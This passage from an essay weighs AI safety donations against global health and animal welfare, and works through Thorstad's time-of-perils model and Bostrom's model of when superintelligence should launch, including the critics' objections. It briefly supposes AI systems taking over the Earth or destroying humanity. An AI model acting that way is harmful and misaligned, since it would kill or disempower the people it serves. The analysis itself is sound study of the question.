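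There may also be more money than the field can quickly use. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Most of that money is held up because there are very few advisers to find and check projects. One commenter replied that he could name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. Coefficient Giving answered that a group can have good uses for more money that still fall short of the funder's standard, which is an example of diminishing returns.

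### Which people a later catastrophe would kill

Lifland's calculation treats a catastrophe at any time this century as killing everyone alive today. A reader of his post pointed out that many of these people will have died of other causes by then, and the rest will be older, with fewer years to lose.

In a hypothetical population where everyone lives to 75 and there are equally many people of every age, people would lose an average of 37.5 years each if everyone died today. If the catastrophe happened in 25 years instead, the people alive today would lose only 44% as many years in total, and if it happened in 50 years, they would lose 11% as many. If the risk is spread evenly over the next century, the average loss is 25% of what it would be today.

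GiveWell's programmes mostly save young children. If a child saved for $4,500 lives another 60 years, each year costs $75. Lifland's estimate of $375 per life for AI safety comes to about $40 per year of life if the risk is spread over a century. AI safety is then less than twice as cost-effective as GiveWell's programmes, compared with twelve times when counting lives. If all the risk comes in the next 25 years, it is about five times as cost-effective per year of life. A donor with a shorter horizon therefore has more reason to choose AI safety if she expects dangerous AI soon.

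Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, calculated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing extinction risk, and as far as he knew, he was the first to do so. He assumed a 1% chance of extinction over the century, which spending $1 billion every year would lower to 0.99%. If all 7.6 billion people then alive died at once, they would lose 247 billion years of life. On his central estimates, $1 billion saves about 330,000 of those years, at about $3,000 each. When he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the average cost was $9,200, within a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

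Reducing extinction risk costs $9,200 per year of life saved, over a hundred times as much as saving children from malaria. Lewis still called it a good buy, because rich countries' health services pay more than that for an extra year of life. He thought it unlikely to be the best buy for someone who counts only existing people, and said we should be suspicious if it were.

Lewis's central figure is more than 250 times higher than Lifland's equivalent figure, although neither counts future people. Their ethical assumptions explain almost none of this gap. Lifland assumed that the risk from AI alone was ten times what Lewis assumed for all causes. He also assumed that removing 1% of the AI risk would cost $3 billion, whereas Lewis's programme costs $100 billion over the century.

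### Whether the money works

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), thought the 80,000 Hours estimate was too optimistic about the projects donors could fund. He suspected that AI safety would beat bed nets only if future people were counted, though it might pass a government's test without them. His opinion deserves some weight because his job was to look for such projects, and finding good ones would have made his own work look more valuable.

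Lifland's table originally had another row, for existential risk in general, at $125 to $1,250 per life. This came from the proposed fund's target of reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for $100 million to $1 billion. A reader objected that the target was what donors should be willing to pay, and that nobody had shown that projects this good existed. Ajeya Cotra's deliberately cautious estimate for pandemic research was $20 billion for the same reduction, or $25,000 per living person saved. That is 200 times the fund's lower figure and more than five times what GiveWell's charities need to save a life.

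In 2023 Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compared existential risk projects with other causes in more detail. She counted everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years, so her results are kinder to existential risk than a count of current lives would be. She didn't try to estimate what real projects achieve. Instead she invented twelve, with different chances of working, failing or backfiring, and calculated how many years of healthy life each would save. Four of them appear below with the alternatives:

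| Use of the money | Cut in extinction risk per $1 billion | Healthy years saved per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Project that usually has no effect | 1 in 50,000 | 13 |
| Project that might well backfire | 1 in 12,500 | 88 |
| Reliable project with a small effect | 1 in 6,250 | 188 |
| Reliable project with a larger effect | 1 in 1,400 | 844 |
| Bed nets | – | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weight on hens | – | 73 |
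| Cage-free campaigns, high weight on hens | – | 1,132 |

Spending $1 billion on AI safety would do ten times as much good as spending it on bed nets if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by about 1 in 6,700. Greaves and MacAskill assume a cut of 1 in 100,000, which would make it roughly half as good as bed nets.

Duffy then considered donors who especially dislike the chance that their money will do nothing or make things worse. Even a slight dislike of this kind made a project worse than doing nothing if, assuming it had any effect, it had a 45% chance of increasing the risk. This matters for AI because Lifland himself was unsure whether past safety work, apart from building the field, had done more good than harm. For example, a comment under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* calls the funder's old grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

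Some safety work is useful even if no great catastrophe was coming. People might fund research on vaccine platforms to stop an extinction-level pandemic, but that research also helped against Covid-19. By one estimate, the Covid vaccines saved 20 million lives. This strengthens the case for pandemic work more than the case for AI safety, whose benefits in smaller disasters are harder to identify.

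### Animals as a rival cause

Animal welfare may be a stronger competitor to AI safety than malaria is. Lifland's $450 figure for animal welfare relied on an estimate that weighted animals by neuron count. One commenter called this about the lowest plausible weight, because chickens respond to suffering in much the same ways as people do. He thought that with higher weights, and ignoring future people, campaigns against factory farming could be 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as reducing existential risk.

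The result in Duffy's model also depends on how much welfare a hen can gain or lose compared with a person. If the figure is only 1% to 4% of a person's, reliable projects against extinction do better than cage-free campaigns. If it is about 29%, the average her organisation used, cage-free campaigns beat every project she considered realistic.

However, farmed chickens live between 40 days and about two years, and farmers who go cage-free usually change the housing for the next flock, so the hens who benefit usually have not hatched when the donor gives. If she leaves out future people because they don't exist yet, she has to leave out these hens too, and a cage-free campaign is worth almost nothing to her. Bed nets mostly avoid this problem, because GiveWell passes on money for its top charities within six months and most of the children they protect already exist. So animal welfare could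 beat AI safety only if the donor ignores future people for some other reason, such as doubting that she can affect them.

### How people actually choose

Alexander replied to Lifland that ordinary people don't make decisions this way. They wouldn't calculate healthy years of life to choose between preventing the death of everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. The effective altruism movement didn't follow such calculations either, since at the time it spent more on global health than on animals and AI combined. A perfectly consistent philosopher would also have to ask whether human extinction might be good on balance because it would end factory farming. Alexander saw longtermism as one of a dozen awkward questions like this. He simply thought extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

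This describes most people well, since they don't give to the most cost-effective charity anyway. Someone who works on AI to protect her family can't do that by protecting strangers from malaria instead. But that doesn't show that longtermists and others rank causes the same way. Lifland noted that Alexander's original argument left out the extra badness of extinction, and he thought people deciding whether to devote their careers to the problem should hear about it.

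A career can also pass the test when a donation doesn't. The recruitment post for Coefficient Giving estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in her first year, and that if nobody took the job, the money would usually go unused for another year. Since that money wouldn't have gone to bed nets anyway, she gives up only her next-best job. If that job would have let her donate $50,000 a year to GiveWell's charities, she would have saved about 11 lives a year. To do more for living people as a grantmaker, she needs to reduce the risk of extinction by only about one part in 700 million each year. Few people get such a job, though, and someone with less influence over AI might save more lives elsewhere.

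### How much future people add

Todd thought that making existential risk the top priority probably requires valuing future generations 10 to 100 times as much as the present one, or more. That would offset a fall in returns by the same factor.

Family concern alone might be just enough to meet Todd's threshold, since in Barro's model it adds up to ten or more generations' worth for parents who weigh the next generation nearly as heavily as their own. For someone whose concern stops at her grandchildren, the total is three at most. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 12,500 future people for every living person far exceeds the threshold, but it assumes that humanity will survive for a million years.

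The philosopher David Thorstad questions that assumption in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He starts with a model by Ord in which every century of human life is worth v and the chance of extinction in every century is r. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

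If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and doesn't affect later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Survival brings v now and v(1 − r)/r afterwards, which add up to v/r. So the project is worth

fr × v/r = fv

The risk cancels out because in a more dangerous world the project has more risk to remove, but the future is also shorter. Even removing all of this century's risk (f = 1) adds only v, the value of one more century. Thorstad also shows that cutting the risk in every century by a tenth, when it starts at 20%, adds only five-ninths of v.

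We can use the same model to check Todd's figure. If the present population has roughly v at stake, including future people multiplies the stake by 1/r, where r is the risk per century. Todd's range of 10 to 100 then corresponds to a constant risk of between 10% and 1% per century. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, the multiplier would be six, which is below Todd's range.

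The multiplier is higher if later centuries are worth more than this one, because more people are alive or their lives are better. At a 20% risk, the multiplier is 25 if value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, and 225 if value grows with the square of time. These gains are large enough for Todd's argument, though Thorstad points out that they are modest beside the astronomical numbers in some longtermist arguments, and that demographers expect the population to shrink.

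### Whether the risk will fall

A much larger multiplier requires the risk to fall sharply. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has dangerous technology but hasn't learned to control it. If we survive, the risk might drop and stay low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One is in danger only for a weekend and will have a long life if she survives, so it makes sense for her to spend a lot on surviving. The other is in danger for a year, so he will almost certainly die whatever he does and may as well enjoy the time left.

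His formulas give the following multipliers when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 18 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 140 | 19 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | 1,350 | 150 | 5 |

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate belongs near the bottom left of this table, because a species that lasts a million years must face a risk of about 0.01% per century. Thorstad has accepted that people who think the present risk is high should probably believe in a time of perils, but he doubts that they have good reasons to believe in one.

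Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, so he tries to work out what particular improvements could achieve. A country with 5% of the world's population, slightly more than the United States has, would be protecting twenty times as many people if it began to act for all of humanity. That falls well short of the thousandfold drop in risk that the largest multipliers need. More patient governments might also help, but voters would probably remove one that was much more patient than they were.

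Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption means less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, this eventually pushes the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but objects that in the model the risk comes from consumption, while the main dangers come from new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. A comment under *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that the result depends mainly on safety research reducing the risk exponentially and fast enough. The model also describes how much societies should spend on safety, and existing budgets for AI safety give little reason to think they will spend that much.

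Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. A colony on Mars would probably not stop an AI that had taken over the Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they are probably many millennia away. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) criticises Thorstad's treatment of the argument for settlement, but shares his worry that dealing with one risk at a time won't secure a long future, and thinks humanity needs "a real game-changer".

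Bostrom has suggested that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk. Thorstad leaves this argument aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. That is a large omission for AI safety, since the people who fear AI most also tend to expect the greatest benefits if it goes well.

Even a less powerful AI would change the calculation if the danger from it comes only once. If humanity managed to control the first superintelligent systems, it wouldn't face the same 10% risk from AI in every later century. On Ord's figures, the other dangers come to about 7% this century. If they stayed at that level forever, preventing an AI catastrophe would have a multiplier of about 15, near the bottom of Todd's range.

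Even a 1% chance that the risk drops to 0.01% per century as soon as this century ends contributes a multiplier of about 100 on its own. Thorstad's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value than against the claim that counting future people could move AI safety from roughly level with malaria to clearly ahead of it. The second claim fails only if a lasting fall in risk is very unlikely and the value of each century doesn't grow, or if a donor gives almost no weight to such speculative chances.

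The benefits of preventing a catastrophe could also fade for other reasons. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that actions today barely change the probability of very distant outcomes, and it cites with approval a Rethink Priorities model that counts no effects of existential risk work after 3023. If the population stays steady, this thousand-year limit keeps the multiplier to about ten.

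Counting future people may also raise the value of rival causes. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use standard models of population growth and give equal weight to present and future generations. They find that some projects that do nothing to prevent extinction also have lasting benefits, and that these projects can be at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk. A donor who multiplies the value of AI safety by 100 to account for its effects on later generations would have to check whether saving children's lives now deserves a multiplier too.

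## How long to delay superintelligence

Longtermists mostly want the same laws and government spending as people who count only those now alive, but more of both. The two groups may want opposite things on the timing of superintelligence. MacAskill warned in 2022 that people who care only about the present generation might push for faster AI, because some people alive today will die before it produces cures.

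In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, deliberately leaving out future generations. This surprised some of his readers because his earlier work had given longtermists their best-known argument for putting safety before speed.

### A risky operation

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is dangerous heart surgery, because the patient will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people alive today have only a few decades left.

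He assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 more years to live. If a launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a chance x of killing everyone, launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching when

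(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. The limit depends heavily on what the new medicine can do. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the obvious alternative, which is to launch later, when it is safer. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. If the launch comes after t years, a person's expected remaining life is

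E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − pe^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of being alive for it, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest when

t = (1/r) ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| t | Best delay, in years | 0.67 |
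| p | Chance that a launch today would kill everyone | 20% |
| r | Continuous rate at which safety work reduces that chance | 0.105, or 10% a year |
| m₀ | Yearly risk of death before the launch | 1/40, or 2.5% |
| m₁ | Yearly risk of death after a successful launch | 1/1,400, or 0.07% |

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. In the example, the best delay is about eight months, and the risk at launch is still nearly 19%.

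The delay is short because waiting leads to about as many deaths as it prevents. In the first year, safety work lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, which saves two people in every hundred. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also leads to two deaths in every hundred people.

Faster safety progress doesn't always justify a longer wait. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, existing people gain too little from waiting and should launch superintelligence at once. If the risk halves every year, they should wait 2.6 years, but if it falls by 99% a year, they should wait less than ten months.

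One of the model's simplifications is to give everyone the same constant risk of death, instead of one that rises with age. This overstates how many people would die during a delay. The model has 2.5% of people dying in the first year, but the actual figure is about 0.8%, since 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year out of the eight billion people now alive. With 0.8%, the formula gives a delay of about 11 years and a launch risk of about 6%. The delay would be slightly shorter if the formula also included the rise in the death rate as people now alive grow older. So even someone who ignores future generations could reasonably wait much longer than eight months.

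The figure of 1,400 years matters less than it seems to. Bostrom agreed with a commenter that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. If people never died after a successful launch, the best delay in the example would fall only from eight months to five. If superintelligence added just 20 years to their lives, the best delay would rise to about 11 years. The best delay depends mostly on whether superintelligence would end ageing, and Bostrom assumes that it would.

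### Discounting, caution and a final pause

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic by discounting later years of life at 3% a year, assuming that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and allowing for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. In the table, the risk falls by 10% a year, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

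| Model | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 95% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| With discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| With better lives after launch | No delay | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| With risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because it reduces the value of the centuries people could gain more than the value of the years they could lose, which are mostly near. Risk aversion also lengthens the delay, but in these cases neither changes it by more than about two years.

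The answer changes more once Bostrom considers when safety research is most productive. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system itself, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months after that, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once the system exists but before its full release. Speeding up earlier development can even be worthwhile if it lets researchers reach this productive period sooner.

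Bostrom also considers developers who don't know how dangerous their system is. They start out thinking that seven levels of risk, between 1% and 99%, are equally likely. They test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk, for example, fails the test 30% of the time. In this case developers do better if they don't fix a launch date but decide depending on the test results, launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing.

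The best launch date also varies from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from a failed launch and may not live to see a later launch. Bostrom concludes that the launch should come sooner if policy gives extra weight to the worst off.

Bostrom warns that none of this is a policy recommendation, because nobody can just choose when superintelligence arrives. A pause might come too early, or push development into military programmes and less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might improve during the pause and cause a sudden, more dangerous jump in AI capabilities when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent. He sees fewer of these dangers when a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends once a competitor catches up. But he thinks such a lead is currently only a few months.

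### If only humanity's survival counts

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, where he counted everyone who might ever live. According to *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a forum post that disagrees with the paper, Bostrom argued that the future could contain more than 10²³ lives if humanity settled space. Faster technology might save billions of people, but even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up 1% of that time, equal to the expected loss from a one-percentage-point risk of extinction.

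That comparison assumes that humanity is safe while it waits. In reality, an engineered pandemic or some other disaster might wipe it out first. Bostrom's 2026 paper doesn't work out the best delay for someone who cares only whether humanity survives, but the same method can provide an illustration. Let s be the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than superintelligence, and assume that a successful launch ends this risk. If the launch comes after t years, humanity survives with probability

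S(t) = e^(−st)(1 − pe^(−rt))

The first factor is the chance of reaching the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. S(t) stops rising when the gain from safer AI equals the loss from background risk:

p(s + r)e^(−rt) = s

Solving for t gives

t = (1/r) ln[p(s + r)/s]

Individual deaths no longer affect the answer, because the people who die during the wait have successors. If s is 0.1% and AI risk again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 29 years, by which time the risk from launching has fallen to about 1%.

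In Bostrom's model, launching superintelligence after 29 years instead of eight months raises humanity's chance of survival from 81% to 96%. But more than half of the people now alive would die before the later launch, and life expectancy for existing people would be about 690 years instead of 1,120. People who prioritize those now alive and people who prioritize humanity's long-term survival would therefore each sacrifice a lot by accepting the other group's date.

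The length of the delay depends on the background risk, which is a guess. Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI add up to about 7% a century, or 0.07% a year, which would lengthen the delay to 32 years. If the risk were 1% a year, the delay would be only eight years.

Bostrom cites a similar model, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which weighs a one-time risk from launching superintelligence against the risk that builds up each year without it. Binder points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it faces a 1% risk of destruction each year, it should be willing to launch at a risk of almost 9%, though humanity as a whole should wait until the risk is about 1%. Sharing a safety technique that lowered the launch risk from 12% to 8% could therefore backfire, because the government might launch when it would otherwise have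 waited.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones models a society deciding how long to use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, even enormous wealth can't compensate for the risk of death, so society should stop sooner. Jones also found that society should tolerate a much greater total risk if AI lowers death rates as well, which helps explain why longer lives influence Bostrom's conclusions so much.

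### If safety research stops making progress

The 29-year delay assumes that researchers can keep removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year. If they ran out of ideas after ten years, the risk would stay at about 7%. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival should then launch at once, because further waiting would add background risk without making AI any safer. If safety work removed less than about 0.4% of the risk each year from the start, she shouldn't wait at all.

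*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that a delay is unlikely to make AI much safer. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found problems and fixed them, and the paper predicts that AI will improve in the same way. If so, a pause would mostly interrupt this learning, and a longtermist would have little reason to support one. The comparison is weaker for a failure that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to fix the problem, though the paper considers such a failure very unlikely.

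The post also questions whether an AI takeover would leave the future empty. An asteroid might, but AI systems that destroyed humanity could build their own civilisation and settle space. The author would still regard the deaths of eight billion people as a disaster, but one that we could weigh against the benefits AI might bring to billions. For a longtermist, much depends on whether the AI civilisation would be worth having. If it contained no conscious beings, or pursued worthless goals, nearly all the value of the future would still be lost.

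The author would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. At today's death rate, about 62 million people would die during the first delay, which would save 800 million lives in expectation. About 620 million would die during the second, which would save 80 million. A longtermist should also accept the first delay, and might well reject the second because, at a background risk of 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting would add almost as much risk as the delay removed.

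### Grandparents and descendants not yet born

An old woman might want superintelligence soon for her own sake but later for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more time to wait for a safer launch. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, and may want an earlier launch for them. He suggests that these concerns might roughly cancel out across the population.

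For people who are already alive, this is plausible. Suppose a grandmother expects to live ten more years and her grandson 70. If the risk from launching is 20% now and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that launching immediately is best for her and waiting about five years is best for him. If each cared about the other as much as about themselves, both would want the date that was best for the two of them together. They would launch immediately, because she would lose more from waiting than he would gain. They would agree because they love each other, even though neither life gets more weight in the total. If grandparents care more about their grandchildren than their grandchildren care about them, the balance would shift towards a later date.

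Delay would do little harm to descendants who haven't been born, unlike relatives who are alive now, but extinction would mean that those descendants never exist. Anyone who wants such descendants therefore has a reason to wait longer, while people who don't want them have no matching reason to go faster. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may care about possible future generations, but he leaves this out of his calculation.

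Barro's model of family concern can show how much difference it makes. Suppose that each generation gives the next a weight of b, and that each later generation has as much at stake in a successful launch as the present one. The later generations then have a combined weight of b/(1 − b). The table below combines Bostrom's model with the survival formula, using the same 20% risk and a background risk of 0.1% a year:

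| b | Combined weight of later generations | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 months | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 years | 10% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 20 years | 2% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 28 years | 1% |
| Only humanity's survival counts | – | 29 years | 1% |

Most of the increase in the preferred delay comes from a concern for the future that falls well short of longtermism. A parent with b = 0.9 gives almost no weight to people 3,000 years from now, yet she would wait more than two-thirds as long as someone who cared only about humanity's survival. Bostrom's short delays depend on ignoring everyone not yet born, including the next few generations.

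A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found something similar by a different method. The commenter asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the same example, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for 1,008 years. People willing to give up half would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

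### Objections to counting only existing people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores what people actually want. Häggström, who is 58, cares about future generations and thinks most people care about much more than their own health and lifespan. He guesses that an average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of everyone being killed in 2030 in exchange for a 1,000-year life, though he has no survey to support this. Bostrom allows for risk aversion, but he takes the amount from studies in health economics, and nobody has experience of choosing between an ordinary lifespan and 1,400 years.

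The researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that people want their children to be happy, don't want the world to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that he had covered concern for children and that AI might help people understand the world by explaining it better. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk. He had planned to include that analysis but left it out because the paper was already long, and he may never write it.

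Bostrom's model leaves out living people's wish that humanity should continue, which is a large omission. That wish is a preference of existing people, even though it concerns people who don't exist yet. Scheffler's argument that living people's projects depend on later generations also supports including it. Someone can therefore reject longtermism and still think that the model leaves out much of what she cares about.

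Another commenter, habryka, called the outlook behind the paper "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for society's decisions. He argued that if earlier generations had adopted it, they would have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. He also thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people went on to live happily. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the outlook as a complete guide, but thinks it might deserve some weight in a "moral parliament" of different views. He added that governments are closer to serving existing citizens than to treating all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on the present population than on climate change or nuclear waste. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

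A thought experiment from the same discussion illustrates that difference. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Each person's odds are the same as in a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets the longer life. The commenter argued that most people would find the deal horrifying, even though it is better than the gamble in one respect, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that he used the 97% figure only to show that taking such a risk would raise life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing people in a lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to progress. But anyone who prefers the certain death of 97% to a 97% chance of extinction because humanity would survive already gives some weight to future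 generations.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Unlike a patient offered surgery, people can't opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He considers requiring everyone's agreement too strict, because it would amount to a complete ban. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that we can study what a decision would do for different people without settling who should make it. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's objection to an actual launch.

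Other objections don't depend on caring about the future. The model assumes that everyone who survives gets a longer life, but the new treatments might reach only the rich. It also treats death as the worst outcome, and some commenters feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence could make other people's lives worse than death. Several asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance that medicine could extend life without superintelligence. He tests a case in which death rates fall sharply before the launch, which lengthens the delay, but he doesn't say how likely that case is. In the discussion he wrote that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, concern for existing people alone would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

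Häggström and Kulveit both worry that readers will ignore the paper's caveats and remember only that speed saves lives. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message".

### Disagreement about risk and disagreement about horizon

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. According to Bostrom, they think doom is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and they propose a treaty with no end date. But they seem to want superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to build it safely.

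Nobody has to be a longtermist to support the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. They could persuade someone who cares only about her own family, provided she accepted their estimate of the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk is 99% and safety work can't reduce it, never launching superintelligence is best for existing people. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* says that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. A longtermist who agreed on both points would also have little reason to delay.

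The two formulas can separate the effect of people's beliefs about AI from the effect of whom they count. The background risk is again 0.1% a year:

| Risk if launched today | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay, existing people only | Best delay, humanity's survival only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 10% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 95% | 10% | 15 years | 44 years |
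| 20% | 1% | None | 79 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31 years | 234 years |
| 20% | 0.1% | None | None |

(For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's own table gives 14 years for existing people. A commenter spotted the error, and his formula gives 31.)

When the risk falls by 10% a year, raising the initial estimate from 20% to 95% adds about 15 years to the best delay, whether the priority is existing people or humanity's survival. Switching the priority from existing people to humanity's survival adds about 28 years at either level of initial risk. The speed of safety progress can matter more than the initial risk or the priority. With a 20% initial risk, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait 79 years if the risk falls by 1% a year, but not at all if it falls by 0.1%.

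People with different time horizons can agree on an immediate launch if they think the risk is tiny or that waiting won't help, and on a long delay if they think the risk is very high. Between those extremes, the best launch date can depend on the horizon. If the risk of launching today were 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and it fell by 10% a year, launching immediately would be best for existing people, even at today's death rate, but someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait 16 years.

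## Policies that only the far future can justify

Delaying superintelligence has drawbacks for living people, but it also makes them safer. Some other policies would benefit most living people very little. A comparison near the end of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) helps to explain why a longtermist might still support them. Parfit considered peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he wrote that most people think the reverse.

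With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would also kill the remaining 80 million. On a person-affecting view, the step from peace to the first war is therefore 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. An impersonal view also counts the descendants the survivors would have had. If there would have been 100 trillion of them, as on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, the second step loses more than 12,000 times as many lives as the first. Parfit pointed out that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so civilisation's history so far could be less than a hundred-thousandth of the whole.

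The comparison assumes that the survivors rebuild. If they had only an even chance of rebuilding, the first war would destroy half of the expected future, and the two steps would be about equally bad.

People can agree with Parfit without thinking that adding happy lives makes the world better. Classical utilitarians would agree because extinction prevents future happiness. Others would agree because they care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements in these areas may be centuries away. Parfit had especially high hopes for non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. In *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, Coghlan suggests a reason that doesn't depend on progress. Human beings can care morally for one another more than for anything else, and a world without them would arguably be much poorer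 even if they had nothing left to discover.

### How people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's claim about what most people believe. In their version, the smaller catastrophe kills 80% of people instead of 99%, so that recovery seems more plausible. They divided 1,251 British respondents into groups that read different descriptions, then repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table gives the share who thought the step to extinction was the greater one, among those who had ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst:

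| What respondents read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% |
| The same, but zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| The same, but people become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A statement that humanity, if it survives, will have a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

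Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think first of the victims and tend to overlook the long-term consequences. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, so anyone who judges by deaths will consider it the greater one. The infertility version comes closest to isolating the loss of future people, because nobody dies early. Even in that version, fewer than half of the participants in either country thought the second step was greater, and the increase among Americans was small enough to be due to chance.

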